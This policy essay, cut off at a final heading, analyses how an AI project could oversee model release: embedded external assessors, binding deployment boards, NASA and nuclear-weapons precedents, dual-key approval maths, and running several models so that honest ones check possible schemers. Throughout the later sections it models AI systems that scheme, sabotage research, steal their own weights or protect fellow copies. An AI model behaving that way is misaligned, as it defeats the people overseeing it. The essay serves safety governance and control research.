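On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four outside groups to examine its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This goes some way towards letting outsiders run their own tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, with access to unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's existing tests missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

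The terms limit what the assessors can learn and publish. Apollo can't publish anything based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can still say when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has weakened its conclusions.

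NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers think the access OpenAI is giving assessors falls far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI's staff reportedly used Slack to discuss GPT-4o's sycophancy, so assessors under the November terms could have missed the best available warning.

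OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is reasonable for a voluntary pilot. But assessors who need a company's consent have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and capture usually starts this way, without bribes. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good independently. OpenAI's protocol does have rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors can publish a bad finding, which may embarrass the company into waiting, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

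### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other leading companies also keep the decision in-house. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided. They had to report a decision to go ahead, and the evidence for it, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors. This was a weaker check than requiring approval, though directors who disliked a decision could replace the chief executive.

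The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework come closer to an internal veto. Once a model reaches a critical level of a dangerous capability, the company may make it generally available only after a corporate governance body, which the company itself appoints, finds the safety case adequate.

A consolidated project would lose the outside scrutiny that comes with competing companies, so its deployment authority would need to be much more independent than any company's is now.

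### A board with binding authority

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board for a centralised project is the most developed answer. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid both training a large model at a new level of computing power and using a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Technical teams would present a safety case at each checkpoint and could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If a five-member board needed four votes, two doubtful members could stop a model.

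The design for a separate deployment authority comes from existing nuclear regulators. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US weapons facilities, has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but need not accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the deployment authority's decisions to be binding, and considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, the closest model.

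In theory, the board would meet the requirement that a refusal be binding. It would have the final say on whether a paused training run resumes, and the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site.

Several other features would make the board rely less on what the leadership chooses to tell it. Teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. A worker with a safety concern could remain anonymous while a surrogate argued the case. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single contact person, who would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint but not manage it, because people who must weigh risk against progress may bias their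 estimates.

The proposal is weaker on evidence. The technical teams write the safety case, so the board would mostly judge an argument made by people who want its approval. The audit and risk teams could challenge that argument, but both belong to the project. The plan also has no rival models, so the board would have no losing candidates to examine. The board would need its own laboratory and the right to test every candidate, which would be easy to add to the written plan.

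Finding independent members would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a strong publication record in machine learning as expertise in catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in that field. Suggested sources of members include METR, Redwood Research and FAR. These groups have the right skills, but some already help companies test their models. A small community of experts may also agree about what to look for, so a board drawn from it would probably share some of the selector's blind spots.

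Protection from dismissal is uncertain too. In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect the heads of federal agencies. A president who wanted a model released could replace the board with a more willing one.

The most serious objection is delay. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers can't yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. Nuclear regulators can use a numerical standard, such as less than one large core meltdown expected in 10,000 years of operation, but nobody knows how to calculate an equivalent for a model that might be hiding its aims. The board may therefore have to refuse every candidate, however good, unless it lowers its standard, which would make its approval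 less informative. A government in a hurry might tolerate one long refusal, but probably not several.

### NASA's technical authority

NASA tried a body of this kind after it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without disaster, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

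In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements, and could waive them, while also being responsible for schedule and cost. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. This covers much of the list above, including the budget and, for waivers, the power to refuse without being overruled.

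NASA set up its version around the start of 2005 under the agency's chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, reorganised it the next year. Engineering and safety staff at NASA's field centres took over technical authority and reported through their own line outside the programmes.

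The hardest test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still damage it. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle could not return safely. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed normally. One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since shuttles had also landed safely after foam strikes before Columbia.

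NASA's authority had expert staff and a separate line of reporting, but the head of the agency overruled its refusal in 2006. The refusal still made the disagreement visible, since two named officials said no and the agency head publicly accepted the risk. By contrast, before Columbia's final descent, the engineers' worries never became a formal objection that a senior official had to answer.

Having two decision-makers can blur responsibility, because each may assume the other has checked. This danger is real when both sign the same form, but smaller when the authority is responsible for the safety finding and anyone who overrides it must do so by name.

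The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing another crew before NASA retired it in 2011. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so we can't tell from the record how much the new authority contributed.

### Rival laboratories in one weapons programme

The US nuclear weapons programme looks more like a consolidated AI project, because rival laboratories compete and check each other's work for a single government. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so the laboratories must judge their weapons from computer models, smaller experiments and old test data. They can't observe the event they most need to understand, and testers have the same problem with an AI model that behaves differently once it is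 in use.

In 2005 the government asked Los Alamos and Livermore, each working with Sandia, to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be easier to maintain and to certify without a nuclear test. The laboratories reviewed each other's designs. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of defence and energy officials, judged the competition, and in March 2007 the government announced that Livermore had won.

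The council chose Livermore's design because it was closer to one that the laboratory had exploded in earlier tests, which made officials more confident that they could certify it without a new test. Los Alamos's design had newer features that officials thought worth studying further. The council weighed how well each design was understood as well as how well it was expected to perform. An AI project could do the same by preferring a model trained with well-understood methods to one that scores slightly higher for reasons nobody can explain.

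The contest can't show whether a hidden flaw would have survived. JASON, a group of independent scientific advisers, reviewed the winning design in 2007 and found that its certification plan needed more work. Congress controlled the money and had wider doubts about whether the country needed a new warhead. It then refused to fund the design for 2008, and nobody built it.

Weapons already in service are checked more regularly. Each year the three laboratory directors separately assess the weapons their laboratories are responsible for and state whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any problem. The law requires each director to use "red teams" of experts to challenge the assessment. The secretaries of defence and energy can add comments, but they must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged, and the reports then go to Congress.

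The directors can only advise. The main safeguard is that no official in between can soften their warnings. An AI project could easily copy this by requiring the heads of its losing teams to write separate assessments of the winner, which the leadership would have to forward unedited. Unlike most of those team heads, laboratory directors often assess weapons that their own laboratories designed, so their reports are not fully independent.

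In 2015 a National Academies committee examined the system in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. It found that peer review was generally healthy but design competition was much weaker. No competition since the end of the Cold War had produced a working prototype, and the replacement warhead had never gone beyond a paper design. The committee recommended contests in which the laboratories would design, build and test prototypes without nuclear explosions, even if the weapons never entered service. It was concerned that people who only review old designs gradually lose the ability to judge new ones.

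A deployment authority would face the same problem if its staff wrote reports about models but never trained any. The losing teams have trained models and could advise the authority, if they still exist. Los Alamos lost to Livermore in 2007 but kept its staff, its budget and its responsibility for warheads already in service, so it could keep checking Livermore's work. An AI project that reassigns its losing teams to the winner's approach frees their computers and salaries, but it also breaks up the group best able to tell an authority what is wrong with the winning model.

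## What does dual-key release gain, and what does it cost?

Under *dual-key release*, a project can release a model only if two bodies approve it. For example, the leadership that picked the winner might hold one key, and a separate deployment authority might hold the other. Requiring two keys lets through fewer bad models than requiring one, but blocks more good ones. How much it helps depends on whether the key-holders make different mistakes, and on whether each still checks carefully when it knows the other is checking.

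### Two approvals or one

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two ways of organising people who screen projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, as when an inventor whom one bank turns down can try another. If there are two independent screeners, and each approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, then:

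chance of approval in a hierarchy = *p*²

chance of approval in a polyarchy = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

Dual-key release is a hierarchy with two screeners. If each screener approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the hierarchy approves 81% of the good projects and 1% of the bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 99% of the good and 19% of the bad.

Neither arrangement is always better. Requiring a second approval pays off if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up:

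share bad × harm × *p*(1 − *p*) for bad projects > share good × benefit × *p*(1 − *p*) for good projects

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that the first screener approves a project and the second refuses it. With the figures above, it is 9% for both aligned and misaligned models, so the value of a second key depends only on the share of each kind and how much good or harm they would do. If 90% of candidates are misaligned, as in the running example, a second key is worth adding unless an aligned model would do at least nine times as much good as a misaligned one would do harm. If 99% were aligned, a misaligned model would have to do 99 times as much harm as an aligned one would do good to justify the second key. A project that trusts its teams will therefore see little point in a second key, even though that trust may be mistaken.

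### What the second key-holder does

In the example of 100 candidates, the first key-holder's test passes 9 of the 10 aligned candidates, 8 of the 80 with a visible flaw and 9 of the 10 with a hidden flaw. The outcome then depends on how the second key-holder checks those 26.

| Second key-holder's check | Aligned models approved | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Chance that an approved model is aligned |
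|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first key-holder's report | 9 | 8 | 9 | 34.6% |
| Repeats the same kind of test | 8.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 47.6% |
| Runs a test that also detects the hidden flaw | 8.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 82.7% |

A second key-holder who only reads the report changes nothing, and one who repeats the test with fresh questions removes mostly models with visible flaws. The test in the last row passes only 10% of the models with either kind of flaw, which makes it stronger than the second test in the earlier examples, which caught few visible flaws.

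The repeated test and the new test each lower the share of aligned candidates that get through from 90% to 81%. For every aligned model blocked, both tests also block eight models with a visible flaw, but the repeated test blocks only one with a hidden flaw, while the new test blocks nine.

Dual-key release also more often leaves the project with nothing to release. With four independent teams, a single key-holder approves at least one candidate 70% of the time. This falls to 53% if the second key-holder repeats the test and 34% if it runs the new one.

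### Keys that fail together

Two keys with independent errors would each have to fail separately for a bad model to get out. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each wrongly passes a share *p* of bad models, then:

share of bad models that pass both = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each key-holder wrongly passes 10% of bad models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of bad models pass both, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. In MacDermott's original example, two independent keys would raise the chance that an approved model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If the keys' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both aligned and misaligned models, the chance rises only to 63%.

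A shared blind spot alone can cause a correlation of about this size, even if luck affects the two tests separately. In the table's second row, each test passes 17 of the 90 misaligned candidates. If the tests were independent across all misaligned candidates, about 3 of the 90 would pass both. About 9 do, which implies a correlation of 0.41.

### Relying on the other key

The formulas assume that adding a second checker doesn't make the first less careful. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this is often false. When US officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Sagan warned that adding them could reduce security.

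Sagan gave three reasons why extra safeguards can backfire, and Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains them with examples. First, an extra component can bring down the whole system. More engines on an aircraft mean more chances of an engine fire, and more guards raise the chance that one of them works for the attackers. Second, people may *shirk*, checking less carefully because they expect someone else to do it. Third, people who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

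All three could affect a dual-key project. A second body with its own copy of the model gives thieves another place to steal it from. The leadership could rush its tests because the authority will test the model again, and the authority could assume that the leadership has already caught anything obvious. Teams might submit riskier models because they expect the two bodies to catch any dangerous ones.

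In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft that year. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft, yet nobody noticed that some switches were apparently upside down. Norman offers no evidence that fewer reviewers would have done better.

Sagan's numerical model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are independent, two guards are 84% effective together and five are only 56% effective. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.95, the force soon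 becomes almost perfectly effective. No public data showed which assumption was right. Bunn added that guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, so reinforcements could make each guard more effective.

With only two keys, shirking would have to be severe to cancel the whole benefit. Suppose one key-holder working alone catches 90% of bad models. Two key-holders with independent errors would do worse only if each caught less than 68%. If shirking lowered each one's rate by 15 points, to 75%, together they would catch 94%, well short of the 99% they would catch without shirking.

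Overcompensation is a bigger danger when the keys' errors are correlated. In MacDermott's example, two independent keys would still do better than one unless careless teams let the share of aligned candidates fall from 10% to about 1%. If the keys' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a fall to 6% would eliminate the gain.

### Evidence from control rooms, hospitals and cockpits

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured shirking directly. In a simulated control room for a chemical plant, 36 people checked an automatic system's decisions against the raw data as one of their tasks. Those who believed they alone were responsible for this fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same decisions fully checked 85.

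Together, the pairs covered 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person alone, though with so few participants a real gain of this size could easily have failed to reach significance. Two people checking independently, each as often as the solo workers, would have covered about 137, so shirking seems to have removed about half of the expected gain. The automatic system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort and not how many errors people caught.

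A key-holder who starts from someone else's report may have a worse problem. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students took part in simulated flights. Some had an automatic aid that announced most events but omitted six. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew their other instruments were always right.

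The aid still improved overall performance, from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. People did better on what the aid could detect and much worse on what it could not, so a first key-holder's report could affect the second key-holder in the same way. Adding a colleague may not solve this. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, cited by Cymek and colleagues, two-person crews made as many errors of these kinds as people working alone.

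Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence on double-checking, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on observers who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses made an independent second check for only 36 (1.0%). For another 92.5%, the check was *primed*, meaning one nurse gave the other information that might influence the result.

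The required double-checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. These results are good evidence that primed checks do little, but the 36 cases of independent checking are far too few to judge whether it works. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided a check is necessary. The nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general, so the checks may not explain the difference.

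Other research is mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference so small that the study's researchers questioned its clinical importance. A review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking with fewer errors.

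Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed why nurses skip or rush checks. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. The researchers recommend keeping the requirement for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to carry it out. A release decision is rare and important enough to justify a proper second check, but a small authority could hesitate to question a powerful leadership, just as a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

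Evidence from aviation also suggests that careful monitoring matters. NASA's *Flight Path Monitoring Good Bad Ugly* cites a 2013 audit of more than 14,000 flights at a large US airline. Flights with poor or marginal monitoring had two to three times as many mismanaged errors as those with the best monitoring. Crews who monitor badly may also fly badly, so the comparison does not show how many errors better monitoring would prevent.

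### Two keys to a nuclear missile

The best-known dual-key system controlled 60 American Thor missiles that stood in Britain between 1958 and 1963, each with a nuclear warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), the agreement of February 1958 made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, American officers had custody of the warheads, and orders came down two separate chains of command. A British officer turned one key to start the launch, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead.

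In principle, this guaranteed joint consent, because each government could physically prevent a launch. It was also meant to reassure the public. During the negotiations, British ministers had asked for a clause that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over some of the missiles. Time magazine later described newspaper photographs of an American major with the keys around his neck, beside their lock, which had two positions marked "War" and "Peace".

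The locks were less secure than they looked. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyhole, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. One officer recalled that finding ways round the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. Twigge and Scott think it just possible for a British crew to have armed a missile without American consent. They consider it virtually inconceivable that an American could have armed one without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch.

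The demand for speed also weakened the separation between the keys. The original plan was to store the warheads apart from the missiles, so a launch would have needed 24 to 57 hours of preparation. With the warheads already fitted, it would take 15 minutes. The governments chose the faster arrangement in May 1960, even though an American official had pointed out that the key would then be the United States' only real control over the warheads. An AI project in a race could make the same choice by installing a model on every ministry's computers before the second key-holder has finished its tests, leaving only a password to prevent the model's full use.

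The keys did not give Britain an independent basis for judgement. In October 1962 British officials learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba from Washington. At the height of the crisis, the prime minister's private secretary had to ask the White House which American missiles in Turkey were operational and who controlled them. The dual-key agreement did not require each government to gather its own evidence before turning its key, so two governments relying on the same mistaken warning could both have consented to a launch.

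Britain's key also covered only the last step. President Kennedy had promised to speak to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan before taking drastic action over Cuba, but the head of the Foreign Office warned that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". An American attack on Cuba could have started a nuclear war without anyone asking Britain to turn a key. The head of Britain's bomber force, in turn, put 59 of the 60 Thors on 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans, though they would have known about it. A second key that covers only public release would likewise place no check on how the model is used inside the project.

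### Who would hold the keys to an AI model

Some existing plans for AI come close to dual-key release. Under the voting rules in Forethought's draft treaty, the United States in effect holds one key and the other founding governments share the second. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the technical teams hold one key and the independent board holds the other. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is more likely to produce a different kind of evidence, because it divides power between builders and overseers rather than between countries.

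Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold both keys internally. Anthropic also introduced two-person authorisation for access to model weights in May 2025. This protects against one person stealing the weights, as the Thor keys protected against one reckless officer, but not against a mistake that both people make.

### Deadlock and override

When the key-holders disagree, the model isn't released. In the example with the new test, the second key-holder would refuse 62% of the models that the first approves, and about 94% of those refusals would be correct. The leadership sees only a model that passed its own test and a refusal that delays release by months, so it will want a way around the refusal.

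It might ask a president or a minister to settle disagreements. If that person always sides with whoever wants to release, one approval is enough and the system becomes a polyarchy. The chance that a released model is aligned would then be 29%, lower than with a single key. Even if the leadership overruled only one refusal in four, chosen at random, the chance would fall from 82.7% to 60%.

Repairing the model and submitting it again is a better option, but a flawed model may eventually pass by luck. A model with a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of passing the new test each time. If a team submitted it five times without fixing anything, and the results were independent, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least once. The second key-holder should therefore count earlier failures against a model until the team can explain what it changed, and must tell the team what kind of flaw it found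 without revealing the test.

Some emergencies may justify an override, for example if an enemy is attacking power stations and only the new model can find the hole in the stations' defences. A rule could let the leadership use the model for that one task for a few days if a named official accepts responsibility. Without such a rule, people would probably make their own exceptions. Norman points out that the most dedicated workers are the ones who get round safety measures that stop them doing their jobs, for example by propping locked doors open.

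A second key-holder who always agrees is harder to notice than an override, because every form still has two signatures. If the authority tested properly only half the time and otherwise just signed, the chance that an approved model is aligned would be 48%, about the same as if the authority repeated the leadership's test. A long run of approvals is a warning sign, but it could also mean that the teams have learned to build better models.

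Bunn's answer for nuclear guards was to measure their performance with mock attacks. An AI project could test both key-holders in a similar way by secretly including models with planted flaws among those it sends them. Each key-holder should also write down its verdict before seeing the other's, so that one verdict doesn't influence the other.

### One key or two to withdraw a model

If both key-holders had to agree to withdraw a model, the model would stay in use after one of them had decided it was dangerous. The project would then be running a model that it could not release under its own rule. The reason for requiring two approvals for release is therefore also a reason to let either key-holder withdraw a model.

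Suppose each key-holder would independently call for the withdrawal of 80% of flawed models and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. If one key is enough, the project withdraws 96% of the flawed models and about 10% of the sound ones. If both are needed, it withdraws 64% of the flawed models and 0.25% of the sound ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the number of votes a committee should require as a balance between these two kinds of error and the cost of evaluation. Withdrawing an office assistant by mistake would lose some work, whereas shutting down a cyber-defence system during an attack could be a disaster. If one key is enough, anyone who captured or deceived one key-holder could also switch off the whole country's AI systems.

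A compromise is to let either key-holder suspend a model briefly but require both to put it back into use. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for training runs is similar, in that staff can halt a run but only the board can restart it. The Thor missiles also took two governments to launch but only one to remove. A British cabinet committee decided to phase them out in July 1962, and Britain did not tell the Americans until August.

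Removing the Thors was relatively easy because Britain had its own bombers. A project that has copied one model into every ministry and laboratory needs a replacement ready, or neither key-holder will dare to suspend the model. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o quickly because it still had the previous one.

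## Is it safer to keep several models in use?

A project could keep a replacement for its main model in reserve, or go further and run several differently trained models side by side, which is called *mixed deployment*. The teams would still compete and the leadership would still rank their models, but it would deploy more than one. Whether this is safer depends mainly on how much harm one scheming model can do while the others are honest.

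### The danger curve

Copies of a model have the same weights, so it is very likely that either all of them are scheming or none are. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (Nardo, 2025) argues from this that running only the most trusted model gives a project the best chance that none of its AIs are scheming, while running a mix gives it a better chance that at least some of them are honest.

To compare the two, Nardo uses a function for the probability of catastrophe when a share *s* of the AIs is scheming:

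F(*s*) = *s*^η

The exponent η (eta) determines how the danger rises with the share of AIs that are scheming. If η is 1, the danger rises in proportion to that share. If η is above 1, the danger stays low until most of the AIs are scheming, and if η is below 1, even a few schemers bring most of the danger.

Suppose the winning model has a 30% chance of scheming. If the project uses only that model, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, because the formula treats a catastrophe as certain when every AI is scheming. Now suppose the winner shares the work equally with a second model, which has its own independent 30% chance of scheming. Both scheme 9% of the time and exactly one does 42% of the time, so:

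risk = 9% + 42% × 0.5^η

The risk falls to 19.5% with η = 2, stays at 30% with η = 1, and rises to 38.7% with η = 0.5.

Much of the benefit disappears if the two models tend to scheme in the same cases. With a correlation of 0.8, both scheme 25.8% of the time and only one does 8.4% of the time. Even with η = 2, the risk is then 27.9%, only slightly lower than with one model.

Adding a second model can lower the risk even if it is less trustworthy than the first. With η = 2 and no correlation, it does so as long as the second model's chance of scheming is below about 56%. Nardo therefore recommends investing in second-best alignment methods if their failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the best method.

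Nardo's example has one trusted type of AI and nine suspicious types. There is a 20% chance that every type schemes and a 20% chance that none does. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trusted type has a 10% chance of scheming, and each suspicious type has an independent 20% chance. Using only the trusted type gives a 26% risk. With η = 5, the best mix gives the trusted type about 19% of the work and lowers the risk to about 20%. No mix can lower it below 20%, because that is the chance that every type schemes.

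*Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment* (2026), which replaces the first essay, shows that a project can also have too much diversity. In its model, all the AIs come from a common training process, which tends to produce schemers with probability *p*. Each AI then departs from that tendency with probability ε. For a large number of models:

risk = *p* × *c* × (1 − ε)^η + (1 − *p*) × *c* × ε^η

Here *c* is the chance of catastrophe if every model schemes. With *p* at 30%, *c* at 1 and η at 2, the risk falls from 30% with no variation to 25% when ε is 10%, and to 21% when ε is 30%. It rises again to 25% when ε is 50%. Variation produces some honest models when the common process is bad, but also some schemers when the process is good. When ε is 30%, where the risk is lowest, each model has a 42% chance of scheming, up from 30% with no variation.

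Better alignment (a lower *p*) and stronger safeguards (a lower *c*) reduce the risk on any curve. So does anything that raises η by helping honest models stop models that scheme.

### Is one honest model enough?

Nardo expects η to be above 1, because one honest model could do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. It could warn its users, point out a hidden weakness in software that the other models had called safe, or save records before another model deleted them. It would also do its best in ability tests, showing testers what a scheming model was pretending it couldn't do. If two models accused each other and no one could tell which was lying, officials would still know that at least one was probably scheming, and would have grounds to stop and investigate.

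But some kinds of harm need only one schemer. A model that leaks a secret, or its own weights, has to succeed only once. A model that corrupts the training data for later models can affect all of them, and sabotaging a small part of a research project may be enough to ruin the rest. In an intermediate case, a project picks one AI at random to make a single critical decision. The risk then equals the share of AIs that are scheming, so η is 1.

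These arguments are about different kinds of harm, so one value of η for a whole deployment is probably too simple. A project might use a mix of models to write software, where an honest model can flag a bad change before anyone installs it, but give only its most trusted model access to secrets, where a warning would come too late.

A comment published with Nardo's first essay explains how much a mix has to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the AIs are aligned and a 50% chance that all are misaligned, and that misaligned AIs would have a 30% chance of stealing their own weights. The overall risk of theft is 15%. If an aligned model and a misaligned one each do half the work instead, the project definitely has a misaligned model, so the mix is worthwhile only if it cuts the 30% risk by more than half. In Nardo's formula, this means η must be above 1.

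The commenter saw two ways this might halve the risk. The misaligned model would have half as many opportunities, and an honest model could monitor it. Reducing opportunities probably helps very little, since a misaligned model may need only one good opportunity to steal its own weights. Monitoring should help more, but the commenter was not sure it would halve the risk and proposed an experiment to find out. Researchers would give a team of defenders two powerful models, either of which might be misaligned. The defenders would win by using the models to solve programming problems without letting any sabotage through, or by exposing a misaligned model.

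### One model to work and another to check

According to the same comment, a project can give the work to the model it suspects least and have a different one check it, instead of splitting the work evenly. If the worker is honest, a scheming checker can't do much harm, because it only reads and reports. The danger comes when the worker is scheming and the checker either is scheming too or misses what the worker did.

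If a worker model and a separate checker model each have an independent 30% chance of scheming, there is a 9% chance that both scheme and a 21% chance that only the worker does. If an honest checker would catch 80% of the worker's attempts to cause a catastrophe and a scheming checker would catch none, the risk is 9% + 21% × 0.2, or 13.2%. The risk rises to 26.6% if the correlation between the two models' scheming is 0.8, and to 30% if the checker is a copy of the worker and copies protect each other.

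Under these assumptions, a separate checker can't make the project less safe than a single model, whatever the shape of the danger curve. In practice, a scheming checker could still do harm by leaking the confidential work it reads, or by raising false alarms until people stopped trusting an honest worker.

The checker must also be capable enough to understand the work. If the winner is much more capable than the runner-up, the runner-up may miss sabotage that a copy of the winner would recognise, but the copy might help to hide it. A second model is therefore most useful when the contest was close, because the runner-up is then a better checker and the project has less reason to think that it picked the right winner.

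Nardo suggests that AI companies could use one another's models as checkers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already run alignment evaluations on each other's models. A consolidated project would have no rival company's models to use, so its losing candidates might be the only checkers available other than copies of the winner.

### Choosing the second model

The runner-up is the obvious choice for a second model, but it may have the same blind spot as the winner because the selector judged both by the same standard.

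In the running example of 100 candidates, the original test misses hidden flaws, while the earlier "different test" catches most hidden flaws but few visible ones. The project picks its winner with the original test, and the table shows the results of three ways to pick its second model, assuming that the two models' flaws are independent.

| Test for the second model | Second model is aligned | It has a visible flaw | It has a hidden flaw | Both models have the hidden flaw |
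|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 34.6% | 30.8% | 34.6% | 12.0% |
| Original test and different test | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Different test only | 11.0% | 87.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Choosing the second model using only a different test almost rules out a hidden flaw shared with the first, but the second model is then very likely to have a flaw that the original test would have caught. It is better to take the candidates that pass the original test and choose among them by a different standard.

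The models may not be independent. If all the teams started from last year's winner, a runner-up chosen with the original test would share any hidden flaw that this year's winner inherited. In that case, the different test would reject most of the losing candidates, which should make the leadership suspicious of the winner too.

A project with a different test should also run it on the winner, but its leaders may not trust a new and unreliable test enough to let it reject their favourite. They might be more willing to use it to choose the second model, where a mistake would do less harm.

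A project could also choose its second model based on how it was trained. Nardo proposes measuring two models' *kinship*, the fraction of training steps they share. If two models share the first 900 of 1,000 steps, their kinship is 0.9. Low kinship doesn't guarantee that models will fail independently, since even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. But kinship is easier to measure than a shared hidden aim, which may not show up in either model's behaviour.

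Low kinship is expensive, though, because most of the cost of separate models is in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Nardo therefore favours making variants after pretraining, with different instructions, training objectives or written descriptions of the character a model should have. These variants would share their pretraining and anything that went wrong in it. A consolidated project whose teams pretrained their models separately has already paid for lower kinship than such variants would have, and it loses that advantage if it keeps only the winner.

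### What competition among providers can guarantee

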